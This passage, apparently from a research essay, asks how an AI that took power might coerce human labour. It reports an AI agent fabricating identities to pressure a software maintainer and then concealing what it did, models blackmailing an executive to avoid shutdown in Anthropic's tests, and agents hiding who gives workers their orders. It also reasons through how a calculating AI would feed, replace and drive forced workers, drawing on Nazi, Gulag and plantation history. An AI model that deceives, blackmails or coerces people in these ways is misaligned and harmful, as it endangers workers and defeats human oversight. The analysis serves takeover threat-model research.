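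Workers also could not tell who was hiring them. The site labelled 300 of the 303 posters as human, including every one that used a software channel. Mehta and Deshkumar found tasks that amounted to fraud, impersonation or gathering information on somebody's behalf, and simple screening rules would have flagged 52 of the 303. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a legal paper, argues that when a person instructs an AI agent and the agent then instructs a hired worker, responsibility is spread so thinly that it is hard to say who is to blame. This would help an AI that wanted to deceive workers about whom they served, because each worker would see only one harmless errand.

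### Blackmail in simulated offices

None of these agents threatened anyone. The best-known tests of whether a model would do so are in *Agentic Misalignment*, a study of 16 models from several developers that Anthropic published in June 2025. In the main scenario, a model handled email for a fictional company and learned from the messages that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon.

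| Model | Share of runs in which it blackmailed the executive |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% |

These rates are a poor guide to how often a model would do this in ordinary use. Anthropic had designed the scenario so that blackmail was almost the only way to avoid the shutdown, and the company knew of no such case outside testing. The models may also have noticed that the story was contrived. When Claude Opus 4 wrote in its reasoning that it thought the situation was real, it used blackmail in about 55 per cent of runs, compared with about 6.5 per cent when it wrote that it was probably in a test. That difference is worrying because it suggests that a model might behave worse outside the laboratory than in it. But the two groups of runs might also differ in other ways, since Anthropic did not assign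 the model's belief in each run.

*Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reran the blackmail scenario and a corporate-espionage scenario on four newer models. In the blackmail scenario, the models refused when they used ordinary step-by-step reasoning, but mostly ran out of space before reaching a decision when they used the paper's method, which makes a model reason through the consequences for everybody affected. In the espionage scenario, they clearly refused with either method. The paper suggests that every developer's training now covers these scenarios because they have been public for so long, and that a proper test would need harder, less familiar ones.

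That explanation is plausible, though the models may simply have improved. The sample is also tiny, with only three runs for each reasoning model under the ordinary method. A model that blackmailed one time in five would still refuse three times in a row about half the time.

Even if a model were willing to make threats, blackmailing one executive is very different from running a mine. Such blackmail does fit the written scenarios, in which AIs threaten a few powerful people and pay everyone else. An AI that held secrets about the head of a power company might threaten only that person and rely on the company's ordinary managers to direct the staff.

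### The maintainer who refused

In the summer of 2026, AI agents put pressure on a real person. *Incident Report*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes 122 runs of a cyber security exercise using seven models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations on the open internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, though it was used in only 43 of the runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

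In the most serious case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project on GitHub. It created several fake people to press one of the project's maintainers to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. When somebody challenged the request in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered returning under another identity. It also left messages on GitHub offering to cooperate with other agents working on the exercise, and later agents found and reused its accounts.

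AISI took the incident seriously because nobody had instructed the agent to deceive people. But AISI had switched off safety filters and allowed open internet access, and in some runs a faulty instruction made the agent believe that the exercise had no legitimate solution. AISI could not establish when the agent knew that it was dealing with real people. It found no resulting harm, but warned that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

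The agent failed partly because it had nothing to threaten the maintainer with. The maintainer lost nothing by ignoring its crowd of invented people, and could presumably have walked away. The same agent might have done better if it had controlled the maintainer's salary or electricity, though AISI's exercise doesn't show how much better. Still, the incident is evidence against the idea that a model has to be superhuman before it will try to manipulate people at work, since this one tried in order to finish a puzzle.

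### Whether people obey machines

In Stanley Milgram's 1963 experiment, an experimenter told volunteers to give another person what they believed were increasingly strong electric shocks. Of the 40 volunteers, 26 continued to the last shock, although the experimenter had no power to make them. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022) reran the experiment with a language model playing the volunteers, who also became less obedient as the shocks grew stronger. Milgram's experiment was probably in the model's training data, so the paper added a different scenario that the model could not have seen. In both scenarios, the simulated volunteers had no conscience to overcome and could not leave the room.

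Experiments with real people and robots are more useful. Cormier and colleagues (2013), at the University of Manitoba, asked volunteers to rename computer files by hand for up to 80 minutes. When volunteers wanted to stop, a man or a small humanoid robot urged them to continue. About 86 per cent of those urged by the man kept going to the end, compared with 46 per cent of those urged by the robot. The task was dull and harmless, so the experiment tested people's patience more than their conscience.

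Robinette and colleagues (2016) tested trust in a robot guide by filling a building with artificial smoke. All 26 volunteers followed the robot instead of leaving the way they had come in, even though half of them had seen it get lost a few minutes earlier. In an emergency, people may assume that a robot with a sign on it can lead them to the exit. That tendency would help an AI that passed off its orders as urgent repairs.

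Both experiments share a weakness with Milgram's. Volunteers may have been obeying the university they assumed was behind the robot, and might have behaved differently if the robot had belonged to nobody. The experiments also lasted less than two hours, whereas people at work have to keep obeying through boredom, tiredness and gossip with colleagues. The worker who bought the snacks had known Luna for some time and had worked out that nothing much would happen.

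### Scam compounds

The closest existing case of forced work under digital supervision involves human captors. In parts of Southeast Asia, criminal groups hold people in guarded compounds and make them run online frauds, such as fake romances and investment schemes. The UN Human Rights Office estimated in August 2023 that at least 120,000 people in Myanmar and about 100,000 in Cambodia might be forced to do this work. The figures are rough because the compounds do not admit inspectors and the number of people held changes. In early 2025, for instance, armed groups that control part of Myanmar's border with Thailand released about 7,000 people.

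Most victims answered an advertisement for a well-paid job abroad. On arrival, they lose their passports and learn that they owe the company for their travel. Guards and fences keep them in. If they miss their targets, bosses beat them or sell them to another compound. Some families pay a ransom. Under the ILO's test, this is forced labour even if the victims travelled willingly.

The work is easy to supervise by computer because nearly all of it is done on one. A boss can read every message a worker sends and count the money that worker brings in. It is also skilled work by the standards of forced labour. The UN office noted that many victims were well educated, could use computers and spoke several languages, and some had held professional jobs. Fenoaltea's theory would predict that beating people is a bad way to get careful, persuasive writing from them. The compounds persist anyway, presumably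 because a badly written message does them little harm when there is always another target to try.

This also shows that a captor doesn't need to be able to observe everything about a captive. A compound needs only walls, a few armed men and software that records output, all of which exist. An AI could read the messages and set the quotas with today's technology, but it would still need people to physically confine the workers.

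In 2022 the ILO, the International Organization for Migration and the campaign group Walk Free estimated that 27.6 million people were in forced labour of all kinds on any given day in 2021. Private employers held 17.3 million of them in work such as farming, building, manufacturing and domestic service. Another 6.3 million were in forced commercial sexual exploitation, and states compelled 3.9 million to work.

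That total is about the same as the 30 million workers in the earlier examples, so compulsion on that scale is not new. But today's victims work for thousands of separate employers, and most do work that is easy to learn and check. No government has ever compelled a workforce to run something as complex as the modern chip industry, where people in several countries depend on each other's parts arriving on time.

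### Workers who can leave

In almost all the cases where software gives the orders, people can leave. Andon Labs, not Luna, employs the staff of the San Francisco shop, with guaranteed pay and full legal protection. According to The Next Web, the lab says that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone. An Amazon worker can resign, and a RentAHuman applicant can ignore the task. Milgram's volunteers could have left at any point, and 14 of them did so before the end. The people in the scam compounds cannot leave, but their captors are human. No one has observed a case in which an AI is in charge of workers who cannot leave.

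The freedom to leave biases the evidence in both directions. People who can leave mostly stay because the job is tolerable, so they correct the manager's mistakes and put up with its oddities. Captives might not, in which case the shop and café would have done even worse. But people who can leave also risk little by refusing, which makes software look weaker than it would be if it controlled their food or medicine. The snack-buying worker, for example, risked only a job in San Francisco.

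Judging which effect is larger requires guessing how people would behave if a machine controlled whether they ate. Testing this directly would be unethical, so the closest substitute is the record of how people have treated their captives and how well those captives worked.

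## Conditions in past forced labour systems

Under a single government, some forced workers have earned ordinary factory wages while others faced almost certain death, so the ruler's cruelty alone cannot explain the difference. Four systems help show what else mattered: the use of foreign workers in wartime Germany, the rocket factory at Mittelbau-Dora, the Soviet Gulag and plantation slavery in the Americas.

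### Foreign workers in wartime Germany

Germany put about 13.5 million foreigners to work within its borders during the Second World War, according to *Forced Labor in the Third Reich* (Spoerer, 2010). At most a fifth of them came willingly. Almost 9 million were there at once towards the end of the war, including nearly 6 million civilians, 2.2 million prisoners of war and about 700,000 concentration camp prisoners.

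German officials used pay, deceit, dependence and force to get people to work. Recruiters first offered German wages, and in the villages of allied countries they sent out drummers and made extravagant promises. When too few people volunteered, officials in occupied countries closed businesses to create unemployment and cut the food stamps of families whose members failed to register for work. When that also produced too few workers, they turned to conscription and to raids on places such as cafés and cinemas. In Poland and the Soviet Union, they began deporting people almost immediately.

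The Nazi regime's treatment of forced workers depended on their nationality and legal status. In *Recent findings on forced labor under the Nazi regime*, Spoerer (2002) draws on his research with Jochen Fleischhacker to sort these workers by whether they could leave, whether they could complain about their conditions, and how likely they were to survive.

| Category | Could leave | Could complain | Survival | Examples |
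|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privileged | Yes | Yes | Close to normal | Slovaks, Croats, Italians until September 1943 |
| Forced | No | Yes | Close to normal | French, Dutch and Belgian civilians |
| Slave | No | No | About 90% for Soviet civilians | Polish and Soviet civilians |
| Less than slave | No | No | Extremely poor | Concentration camp prisoners, Soviet prisoners of war |

The phrase "less than slave" comes from Benjamin Ferencz, who wrote a book about Jewish forced labour. It fits because a slaveholder normally has an economic interest in keeping slaves alive, whereas many guards of the SS, the Nazi organisation that ran the concentration camps, drove prisoners to their deaths. About 2.5 million of the 13.5 million workers died, most of them camp prisoners or Soviet prisoners of war.

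In Nazi Germany, a skilled worker from western Europe earned 40 to 50 Reichsmarks a week, as a German did. Poles and "eastern workers", the German term for civilians from the occupied Soviet Union, earned the same gross wage on paper, but special taxes and charges for food and lodging left them with a few marks or less. Employers also gave them less food. Most Poles worked on farms and could eat a little better, while eastern workers in industry were constantly hungry. Excluding those sent to concentration camps, about 10 per cent of eastern workers died, six times the death rate of German workers of the same age.

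Few of the civilians lived under guard. The first eastern workers arrived in early 1942 to find barbed wire and sentries, but within months the authorities realised these were unnecessary. The workers' homes were either under German occupation or on the far side of the front, and many who ran away were only looking for a more tolerable job inside Germany. A captor who controls enough territory can therefore do without most of the guards and fences otherwise needed to prevent escape.

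Employers could have the Gestapo, Nazi Germany's secret police, lock a worker up in a "work education camp" for three to eight weeks. Conditions there were roughly as bad as in a concentration camp, but companies preferred these camps because the worker usually came back. Companies also expected the sight of a badly beaten colleague to frighten the other workers. Cruelty to a few people can make threats against many more believable, so it may benefit whoever controls the workers even when it leaves the victims unable to work.

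Conditions also depended on the employer's size. Some farmers accepted their foreign labourers almost as members of the family. In large companies, managers were often indifferent, which left the workers at the mercy of foremen and kitchen staff.

### What companies got from camp prisoners

The SS rented concentration camp prisoners to companies by the day. From October 1942 the fee was 4 Reichsmarks for women and unskilled men and 6 for skilled men, which was 45 to 65 per cent of a German worker's pay. The daily fee encouraged long shifts, because at 4 Reichsmarks a day an hour's work cost 50 pfennigs over eight hours and 33 over twelve.

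The chemical company I.G. Farben used about 35,000 prisoners at its plant at Auschwitz-Monowitz, and between 23,000 and 30,000 of them (66 to 86 per cent) died. The company insisted that no more than 5 per cent of the prisoners could be off sick at a time, and it paid nothing for anyone who was ill for more than 21 days. The SS took sick prisoners back to Auschwitz and sent others in their place, so a labourer's death cost the company almost nothing.

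Prisoners on building sites lived for only a few months on average. Those in factories were much more likely to survive, partly because they worked indoors and partly because employers had spent several weeks training them and would have had to train replacements. Spoerer's rule of thumb is that the more skill a job required, the better the prisoner's chance of survival.

Historians disagree about how much these prisoners produced. Ulrich Herbert and Karin Orth put a prisoner's output at no more than 15 per cent of a German worker's, while later estimates range from 30 to 70 per cent. Companies paid 45 to 65 per cent of a German's wage for each prisoner, so they would have saved money on labour only if output was towards the top of the later estimates. They rented prisoners anyway because the army had taken their German staff and armaments contracts were lucrative. Forced labour can make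 sense for an employer who has no free workers to hire, even when free labour would be better value.

From 1943, I.G. Farben tried to raise output by letting prisoners who worked hard earn camp money, which they could spend on toothpowder, cigarette papers or a visit to the camp brothel, but not on the food they needed most. Productivity did not rise as the company had hoped. Late in 1944, shortly before the Red Army arrived, chemical companies in the region admitted that food affected performance and money did not, and decided to feed prisoners according to their output.

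### Rocket production at Mittelbau-Dora

After British bombers attacked the German army's rocket research centre in August 1943, Germany moved production of the V-2 ballistic missile into tunnels near Nordhausen. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Mittelbau Main Camp* describes how the SS brought in 107 prisoners on 28 August and thousands more over the following months. Building barracks would have diverted labour from the tunnels, so the prisoners slept underground beside the blasting, and some did not see daylight for months. They worked 12 hours a day with little water and too few toilets.

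Registered deaths rose from 5 in September 1943 to 669 in January 1944, when the camp had 12,682 prisoners. At that rate, about 5 per cent a month, almost half the prisoners would have died within a year. The SS also sent away three transports of 1,000 dying people each, and the museum puts the real toll by early April at nearly 6,000.

Conditions improved once assembly was under way and the prisoners had moved into barracks. The University of Alabama in Huntsville's *Slave Labor* gives 995 deaths over the next seven months, or about 140 a month, though the SS kept this figure down by sending weak and sick prisoners elsewhere, where some of them died. The SS chose the best-educated and most technically qualified prisoners, mainly western Europeans, for the assembly line. It moved exhausted prisoners to harsher and harsher work and then to subcamps and "death blocks", a process the historian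 Jens-Christian Wagner calls "mobile selection".

Mittelwerk, the state company that built the rockets, had an interest in keeping its assembly workers. It supplied shoes to the camp and paid bonuses that prisoners could spend in the canteen. But in June 1944 its directors had to order German staff not to beat prisoners or stab them with sharp instruments.

Five to six thousand prisoners worked for Mittelwerk alongside two to three thousand German civilians, or about one German for every two prisoners. This ratio shows how many free workers the factory needed to make forced labour productive. It is not a ratio of guards to workers, because the Germans also did skilled work and the SS supplied separate guards. Subterranea Britannica's *Nordhausen V2 Factory and Dora Concentration Camp* puts output at 4,575 rockets between August 1944 and March 1945. From September the factory made 600 to 700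 a month, against a target of 900.

Prisoners under threat of death assembled complicated machines, though more slowly and less well than their captors wanted. The assembly line may have helped to control them. Hachtmann's *Fordism and Unfree Labour* treats assembly-line production under the Nazis as a "technology of domination" as well as a way of organising work. A line sets everyone's pace and splits a difficult job into short tasks that a foreman can check, much as a program like Manna would through a headset.

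Most prisoners in the Mittelbau concentration camp system did not build rockets. In March 1945 the system held about 40,000 people. Fewer than 6,000 prisoners at the main camp worked in production, as did those at a few small subcamps. Most of the others dug tunnels and put up buildings. Wagner estimates that over 20,000 people died, more than 8,000 of them when the SS evacuated the camps in the last weeks of the war.

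### Sabotage and suspicion

Historians disagree about how much the prisoners at Dora damaged the V-2 rockets. Many of the rockets missed their targets, and Spoerer connects this with an international resistance organisation that sabotaged production. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum thinks that sabotage was mostly the work of individuals and does not explain the failures, because the V-2 had so many technical problems. The SS also struggled to tell sabotage from technical faults and often hanged prisoners on little evidence. The museum counts more than 200 public hangings for sabotage at Dora. Skilled work saved many prisoners from the tunnels, but it also exposed them to accusations of sabotage that prisoners carrying rocks would not have faced.

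Known sabotage was rare in Germany as a whole. Shortly after the war, a former security official estimated that foreigners had committed an average of 6,800 acts a year, almost always for personal reasons. With several million foreign workers in the country, that is roughly one act per thousand workers a year.

That rate changes the earlier chip technician example, which assumed that compulsion would add one percentage point to the yearly chance of a technician wrecking a $10 million machine. Adding a tenth of a percentage point would cost $10,000 a year on average instead of $100,000, and compulsion would then be profitable once one guard could watch more than six people. But the official could count only the acts that somebody noticed, and many foreign workers were on farms, where there was little to break, so the rate for technicians could be much higher.

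### The Soviet Gulag

The Soviet secret police ran the Gulag, a network of labour camps, from 1930 until the late 1950s. It existed partly because free workers wanted high pay to go to remote northern Siberia, whereas officials could send prisoners there by decree. Norilsk, a mining and metalworking complex in the far north, was one of the largest sites, and its camp used close to 100,000 prisoners, according to Borodkin and Ertz in *Coercion versus Motivation*. In *Forced Labour in Noril'sk*, Ertz (2007) argues that its administrators treated prisoners primarily as an economic resource, with isolation and punishment secondary, and he thinks the same was true of Stalinist camps in general.

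That did not guarantee survival. *Unequal bargaining power* (Lorenzo, 2009), a blog post about Paul Gregory and Valery Lazarev's book *The economics of forced labor* (2003), reports that 15 per cent of camp inmates died in 1933, during the famine that followed the seizure of peasants' farms. A few years later, mass arrests sent so many new prisoners to the camps that they disrupted production. The state controlled both the food supply and the police, and it damaged its own workforce through policies it had adopted for other reasons.

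Camp officials tied food to output, so a prisoner who missed the quota got a smaller ration. If the ordinary ration is barely enough to live on, a smaller one weakens the prisoner and makes the next quota harder to meet, so the blog post calls the penalty particularly counter-productive. It would make sense only for a prisoner who was well fed and lazy. The regime kept underestimating the costs of coercion. It also tried bonuses and honorary titles.

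Prisoners also exaggerated how much they had done, which was known as *tukhta*. A brigade might report more timber than it had cut and collect the full ration. Foremen needed to be good at this to keep their brigades alive, and camp bosses often had little reason to expose it because they had their own production plans to meet. Even output that is easy to count can easily be falsified if the people counting it benefit from a high number.

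Soviet labour camps came to depend more on rewards over time. Borodkin and Ertz (2005), in *Forced Labour and the Need for Motivation*, found that administrators combined force with material incentives even in the camps, where force was easiest to use. In an earlier version of the paper, they write that inmates were earning wages by the end of the system and that the main distinction between slave and free labour had blurred.

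Officials could also reward prisoners by shortening their sentences. *Trading Effort for Freedom* (Ertz, 2005) studies workday credits, which prisoners earned by meeting or exceeding the plan. If each day they met the plan counted as two days served, prisoners who met it every day would finish a ten-year sentence in five years. Credits require no extra food or money, but a camp that honours them loses its best workers first.

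It is still unclear how the output of Gulag prisoners compared with that of free workers. In *The Economy of the OGPU, NKVD and MVD of the USSR, 1930-1953*, the historian Oleg Khlevnyuk calls the efficiency of the camp economy an extremely complex problem. The camps mainly supplied unskilled labour in places where hardly anyone would go voluntarily, so there is often no free workforce to compare them with.

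The Soviet secret police kept a small number of scientists and engineers in prison laboratories called *sharashki*, where they designed aircraft and other equipment and ate much better than camp prisoners. Sergei Korolev, who later led the Soviet space programme, nearly died in a gold mine in Kolyma, in the far east of Siberia, before the authorities found a use for his skills and sent him to a *sharashka*.

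### Plantation slavery in the Americas

Plantation owners in the United States and the Caribbean usually bought people outright and expected to own their children. This gave them a stronger financial interest in keeping their workers alive than companies that rented prisoners by the day had. Even so, people on Caribbean sugar plantations often died within six to ten years, because planters could buy replacements from slave ships. In the United States, which banned the import of slaves in 1808, people on cotton plantations generally lived much longer.

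On large plantations, overseers organised field hands into gangs that worked at a steady, intense pace. At harvest, planters often weighed each person's cotton every evening and recorded the weight in an account book, and anyone who fell short risked a whipping. Cotton suited compulsion unusually well because an overseer could see the whole gang at once and each person's output could be weighed, as Fenoaltea's theory of effort and care would predict.

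In *Time on the Cross* (1974), the economic historians Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman claimed that slave plantations had been 40 per cent more efficient than free farms in the North, that planters relied less on coercion than people supposed, and that slaves lived about as well materially as free city labourers. They wrote the book partly to overturn what they saw as a myth that slaves had been inferior workers. According to Econlib, their claims drew a great many objections.

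Parman's (2012) lecture slides, *American Economic History*, show how the efficiency of southern farms varied with the number of slaves in 1860. Northern farms score 100. The "Old South" means the longer-settled eastern states, and the "New South" the newer cotton lands to the west.

| Region | No slaves | 1 to 15 slaves | 16 to 50 slaves | 51 or more slaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old South | 98.4 | 103.3 | 124.9 | 135.1 |
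| New South | 112.7 | 127.2 | 176.1 | 154.7 |

Free farms in the New South also did better than northern ones, which suggests that good soil or a valuable crop explains some of the slave farms' advantage. Their advantage over free farms in the same region was smaller, at about 21 per cent in the Old South and 36 per cent in the New South. It jumps at around 16 slaves, which is consistent with gangs being the cause, since smaller farms could not organise them properly.

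These figures measure *total factor productivity*, the amount a farm produces from all its inputs together. San José State University sets out the method, which assumes that output *Q* depends on labour *L*, capital *K* and land *T*:

*Q* = *A* × *L*^α × *K*^β × *T*^γ

Dividing output by the combined inputs gives the efficiency score *A*. The New York Review of Books objected that this ratio cannot support the conclusions Fogel and Engerman drew from it. *A* reflects any input that is not measured. Suppose that α is 0.6 and that slaves did 25 per cent more labour than the records show, through longer days or faster work. The score would then be about 14 per cent too high, since 1.25^0.6 is 1.14. Explaining the whole 40 per cent this way would take about 75 per cent more labour than the records show. The score also depends on prices, so a plantation would look more efficient when cotton prices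 were high.

*The Baptist Question Redux* (Pseudoerasmus, 2015), an economic history blog post, criticises historians for often saying "productivity" without specifying whether they mean output per worker, per hour or per unit of all inputs. The choice of measure matters because about two-thirds of the people on a plantation worked, compared with one-third of a free population. Planters put children and the elderly to work and ran nurseries so that mothers could return to the fields. A plantation could therefore produce twice as much per resident as a free community even if each worker produced the same amount.

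People also confuse output per worker with output per hour when they argue about how emancipation affected productivity. If freed people worked shorter days, output per worker could fall while output per hour stayed the same. Pseudoerasmus notes that the economic historians Roger Ransom and Richard Sutch dispute whether productivity fell at all.

Harsh treatment also does not explain why cotton output per worker rose before the Civil War. *Baptism by Blood Cotton* (Pseudoerasmus, 2014) attributes the rise to better cotton plants, drawing on research by Alan Olmstead and Paul Rhode. It notes that Caribbean sugar plantations used very harsh gang labour, yet labour productivity there apparently grew little or not at all before 1800. Force may have kept people working at a punishing pace, but there is a limit to how fast anyone can work.

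### Five things that shaped conditions

Five variables recur in these cases: how easily the master could replace a worker, how long the master expected to need the work, how skilled the work was, how easy it was to monitor, and how the master regarded the workers.

| | Wartime Germany | Mittelbau-Dora | Gulag | Plantations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing a worker | Easy for camp labourers, harder for trained workers | Easy for tunnellers, harder for assemblers | Easy while mass arrests continued | Easy in the Caribbean while slave ships came, harder in the United States |
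| Expected need | The length of the war | Months for building, longer for assembly | Years, with no fixed end | A lifetime, and the children's lifetimes |
| Skill | Low to high | Low in construction, high in assembly | Mostly low, with a few scientists | Mostly low |
| Watching the work | Varied by workplace | Pace easy to watch, defects hard to explain | Output easy to count and to fake | Easy in gangs and at the scales |
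| View of the workers | Ranked by race | Mostly expendable | A resource, and often enemies of the state | Property, and racially inferior |
| Result | About 10% of eastern workers died, and at least 66% of prisoners at Monowitz | More than 20,000 deaths | 15% of inmates died in 1933 | Six to ten years of life on many Caribbean estates, much longer in the United States |

Forced labourers were usually in the most danger when they were easy to replace. This explains the deaths at Monowitz and in the Caribbean, and the contrast between tunnellers and assemblers at Dora. But strong enough hatred could override the economic interest in labour, as it did with Soviet prisoners of war in 1941. Germany already had a labour shortage, yet the army let about 2 million of the 3.35 million it had captured starve to death within a few months. Its leaders regarded these men as subhuman and did not yet plan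 to use them as workers in Germany.

Skill protected people less reliably than Spoerer's rule of thumb might suggest. To be protected, a worker needed a rare skill, a job that used it, and a master who knew its value. A qualified prisoner whom the SS put to work carrying cement was as expendable as anyone else. The Soviet authorities sent Korolev, a rocket engineer, to a gold mine, and the assemblers at Dora lived under threat of hanging for faults they may not have caused.

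Being needed for the long term also gave workers limited protection. Caribbean planters owned their workers for life but worked many of them to death, since buying another adult was cheaper than keeping a worker healthy. Easy monitoring let overseers drive cotton pickers harder, but at the Dora concentration camp, prisoners were in danger because the SS could not judge their work.

### What this suggests for workers under an AI

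What follows is inference from human masters to an AI that expected to need people for a few years.

Labourers would be easy to replace, with perhaps a hundred people alive for every job. Suppose that better food and medicine cost $5,000 a year and cut a worker's yearly risk of death by 20 percentage points. Losing the compelled labourer in the earlier example, who produces $54,000 a year, and spending four weeks training another would cost about $4,000 in output. The lower risk of death would therefore save only about $800 a year, too little to justify the care by itself. But the care would pay for itself if it also raised the labourer's output by about 8 per cent, and the German companies found that food did improve performance. A calculating AI would therefore probably feed labourers well enough to work hard and replace those who became seriously ill or injured.

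By the same calculation, it would pay to care for the technician. If a replacement took two years to train and a compelled technician produced $210,000 a year, each death would cost $420,000, and $5,000 worth of care would save $84,000.

If an AI needed people for only about three years, it would gain nothing from children, who could not grow up in time to work. American slaveholders ran nurseries because they owned the children's future labour. Wartime Germany had no such plans for most eastern workers' children. It made the mothers work until just before they gave birth and put many of the babies in homes where, according to Spoerer, 25 to 50 per cent supposedly died. An AI with a short horizon would also have little reason to prevent illnesses that take ten years to develop, such as lung disease from mine dust. It might not train new technicians either, which would make the existing ones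 more valuable.

Skilled workers would probably get the best food and housing, as they did in the Soviet laboratories and, to a lesser extent, on the rocket assembly line. They would also be the most likely to be accused of sabotage. An AI that understood its machines well could tell a fault from sabotage better than the SS could, which would make innocent technicians safer. In the early years, it might not understand its machines that well.

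Cameras and sensors would make most physical work easier to watch than ever before. An AI could check how much ore a miner had dug, so workers could rarely get away with faking output, as they did in the Gulag. It might need few fences, since people under a ruler of the whole world would have even fewer places to run to than eastern workers had in 1942. Closer watching might reduce indiscriminate beatings, because the AI would know who was slacking. The AI could also hold everyone to the fastest pace their bodies could stand, without the pauses that human overseers miss.

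How an AI would regard its workers is the hardest thing to infer. It might have no racial hatred or wish to humiliate anyone, which would remove the cause of some of the worst treatment in these cases. But indifference alone was enough to produce appalling conditions in large German companies. If the AI relied on human guards, their attitudes would matter too. SS guards kept using familiar forms of violence long after these were plainly harming production. An AI could watch its guards as closely as its miners, but it would intervene only if the mistreatment harmed its interests or it cared about the victims.

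## What happened to forced workers when the need for them changed

Unlike an AI during the dependence period, few of the masters in the last section expected to stop needing forced workers altogether. But the value of forced labour sometimes changed sharply. It rose for Soviet prisoners of war in 1942 and for enslaved people in the British Caribbean after 1807. It fell for people who grew old or disabled on plantations, for camp prisoners as Germany lost the war, and for Gulag prisoners by the early 1950s. Their masters' responses are the closest evidence there is about what would happen at the end of the dependence period.

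### Soviet prisoners of war

About 2 million Soviet prisoners had died in German hands by early 1942. The army deliberately set rations at a level that starved thousands, according to the Stiftung Sächsische Gedenkstätten's *Wehrmacht and prisoners of war*. In October 1941 almost 5,000 prisoners died each day, the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum reports, many of them in camps where the only shelter was holes they had dug themselves.

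In January 1942 Hitler authorised better treatment of the prisoners, and they got slightly more food. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Forced Labor* explains that he had expected a quick victory, but a Soviet counterattack in December had shown that the war would be long, and the German economy was running dangerously short of workers.

More than three million Soviet prisoners died in German captivity during the war, so at least a million died after the change. Deaths averaged roughly 250,000 a month before it and 26,000 a month afterwards, partly because so many prisoners were already dead. Rations stayed below those of other prisoners until the end of the war, and death rates rose sharply again in 1943 and 1944 while the men were mining coal and building roads, although Germany needed workers as badly as ever.

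The labour shortage explains the timing of the policy change, but Nazi ideology limited how far it went. The SS killed millions of Jews in occupied Poland in 1942, during the same shortage. Prisoners who were working were also killed. Birkbeck's *Executing Soviet POWs* describes how the authorities searched labour camps inside Germany for suspected political enemies and regularly executed them in concentration camps.

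### Sugar colonies after the slave trade

Before 1807, Caribbean planters could replace the people they worked to death. Raising a child generally cost a Jamaican planter more than buying an African off a ship (Sheridan 1983, *The Slave Trade to Jamaica, 1702-1808*), and planters worked this out themselves (Morgan 2006, *Slave Women and Reproduction in Jamaica, c.1776–1834*). Over the eighteenth century, Jamaica needed some 575,000 new captives to increase its enslaved population by about 250,000.

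Parliament abolished the British slave trade in 1807. Planters had expected this, and British ships carried more than 400,000 Africans across the Atlantic in the 1790s, the trade's busiest decade. After 1807, a planter who lost a worker could buy a replacement only from another owner in the colonies.

By Sheridan's rough calculation, deaths in Jamaica exceeded births by about 3.6 per cent of the population a year at the start of the eighteenth century and 2 per cent at its end. After the trade stopped, the island's enslaved population shrank from 347,000 in 1810 to 319,000 in 1830, or about 0.4 per cent a year, according to estimates in Higman (1986), *Population and Labor in the British Caribbean in the Early Nineteenth Century*. The improvement had therefore begun decades before the trade ended, and part of the later improvement would have happened anyway, because newly arrived Africans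 had died in especially large numbers.

Historians disagree about whether planters treated enslaved people better after 1807. Paton (2007), in *Enslaved women and slavery before and after 1807*, argues that planters worked them harder. Jamaica's exports fell less than its enslaved population did, so each worker must have produced more, and there were few technical improvements to explain the increase. Many estates were in debt, and the need to sell each season's sugar outweighed the long-term benefit of a healthy workforce.

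Ward (2022), in *Demographic trends in late-slavery Jamaica, 1817-32*, disagrees. He separates people born in Africa from those born on the island, and finds that deaths exceeded births mainly because the last African-born people were growing old. By the late 1820s the Jamaican-born population was replacing itself, and many more infants and young children were surviving. Since those children would not be able to work productively for years, Ward concludes that owners were looking after their long-term capital.

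Both could be partly right. A planter who could no longer buy adults had good reason both to keep babies alive and to get more work out of the adults he had. The owner of Mesopotamia, a Jamaican estate, stopped buying Africans in 1792 because the trade appalled him, and then sent more women into the cane fields. Brasenose College's *Research Sketch* reports that women who arrived after 1792 had a 55 to 75 per cent higher risk of death than those who arrived earlier. Forster and Smith's *Surviving slavery* found no such pattern among the men. This is only one estate, but it shows that making workers harder to replace can shorten some of their lives.

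Planters also tried to raise the birth rate. Some paid mothers whose babies survived a month, and from 1792 Jamaican law exempted women with six living children from hard labour. Planters lost their incentive to encourage births in 1834, when Parliament freed the youngest children and made everyone else work for their former owners as "apprentices" for a few more years. Paton writes that many planters then tried to force the exempted women back into the fields. In 1836 a magistrate gave Eliza Hall, a mother of ten, seven days in solitary confinement for refusing to work. Of the masters in these cases, the planters of the apprenticeship years were most like an AI waiting for robots to replace its workers, because they knew roughly when they would lose their workers and had no claim on the next generation.

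### Old and disabled people on plantations

At emancipation, British officials classed 30,088 of the 667,000 enslaved people in the Caribbean as "aged, diseased, or otherwise noneffective", according to Higman. *Superannuated* (2019), an article on old age under slavery, finds the labels "superannuated" and "no value" in American plantation logbooks, and argues that owners measured age by how much labour a person had left.

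Enslaved people labelled "useless" often went on working. In the 1830s Samuel Barker, a Charleston lawyer, listed the 87 people on a plantation and marked some of them "useless". The entries, quoted in *Useless*, a study of disability under slavery, include Old Stephen, who raked trash, Old Betty, a nurse and midwife, and Bess, a "feeble" woman of 23 who could cook. They were useless only as field hands. Somebody had to cook and look after the sick, and an old person who did so freed a stronger one for the fields.

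Some owners got rid of people who cost more than they produced by setting them free. Maryland passed a law to stop this in 1752. According to its preamble, in the Nabb Research Center's *An Act to prevent disabled and superannuated Slaves being set free*, "sundry Persons" had been freeing disabled and elderly slaves. By 1784 both Maryland and Virginia had banned owners from freeing anyone over 45, according to *Aging and Antislavery*. Such laws were meant to protect taxpayers by making private citizens pay for old people's upkeep, according to Historic Hudson Valley's *stories about elders*. Pierre Van Cortlandt of New York freed the people in his household in his 1814 will, but a woman named Phillis remained a slave because she was 48.

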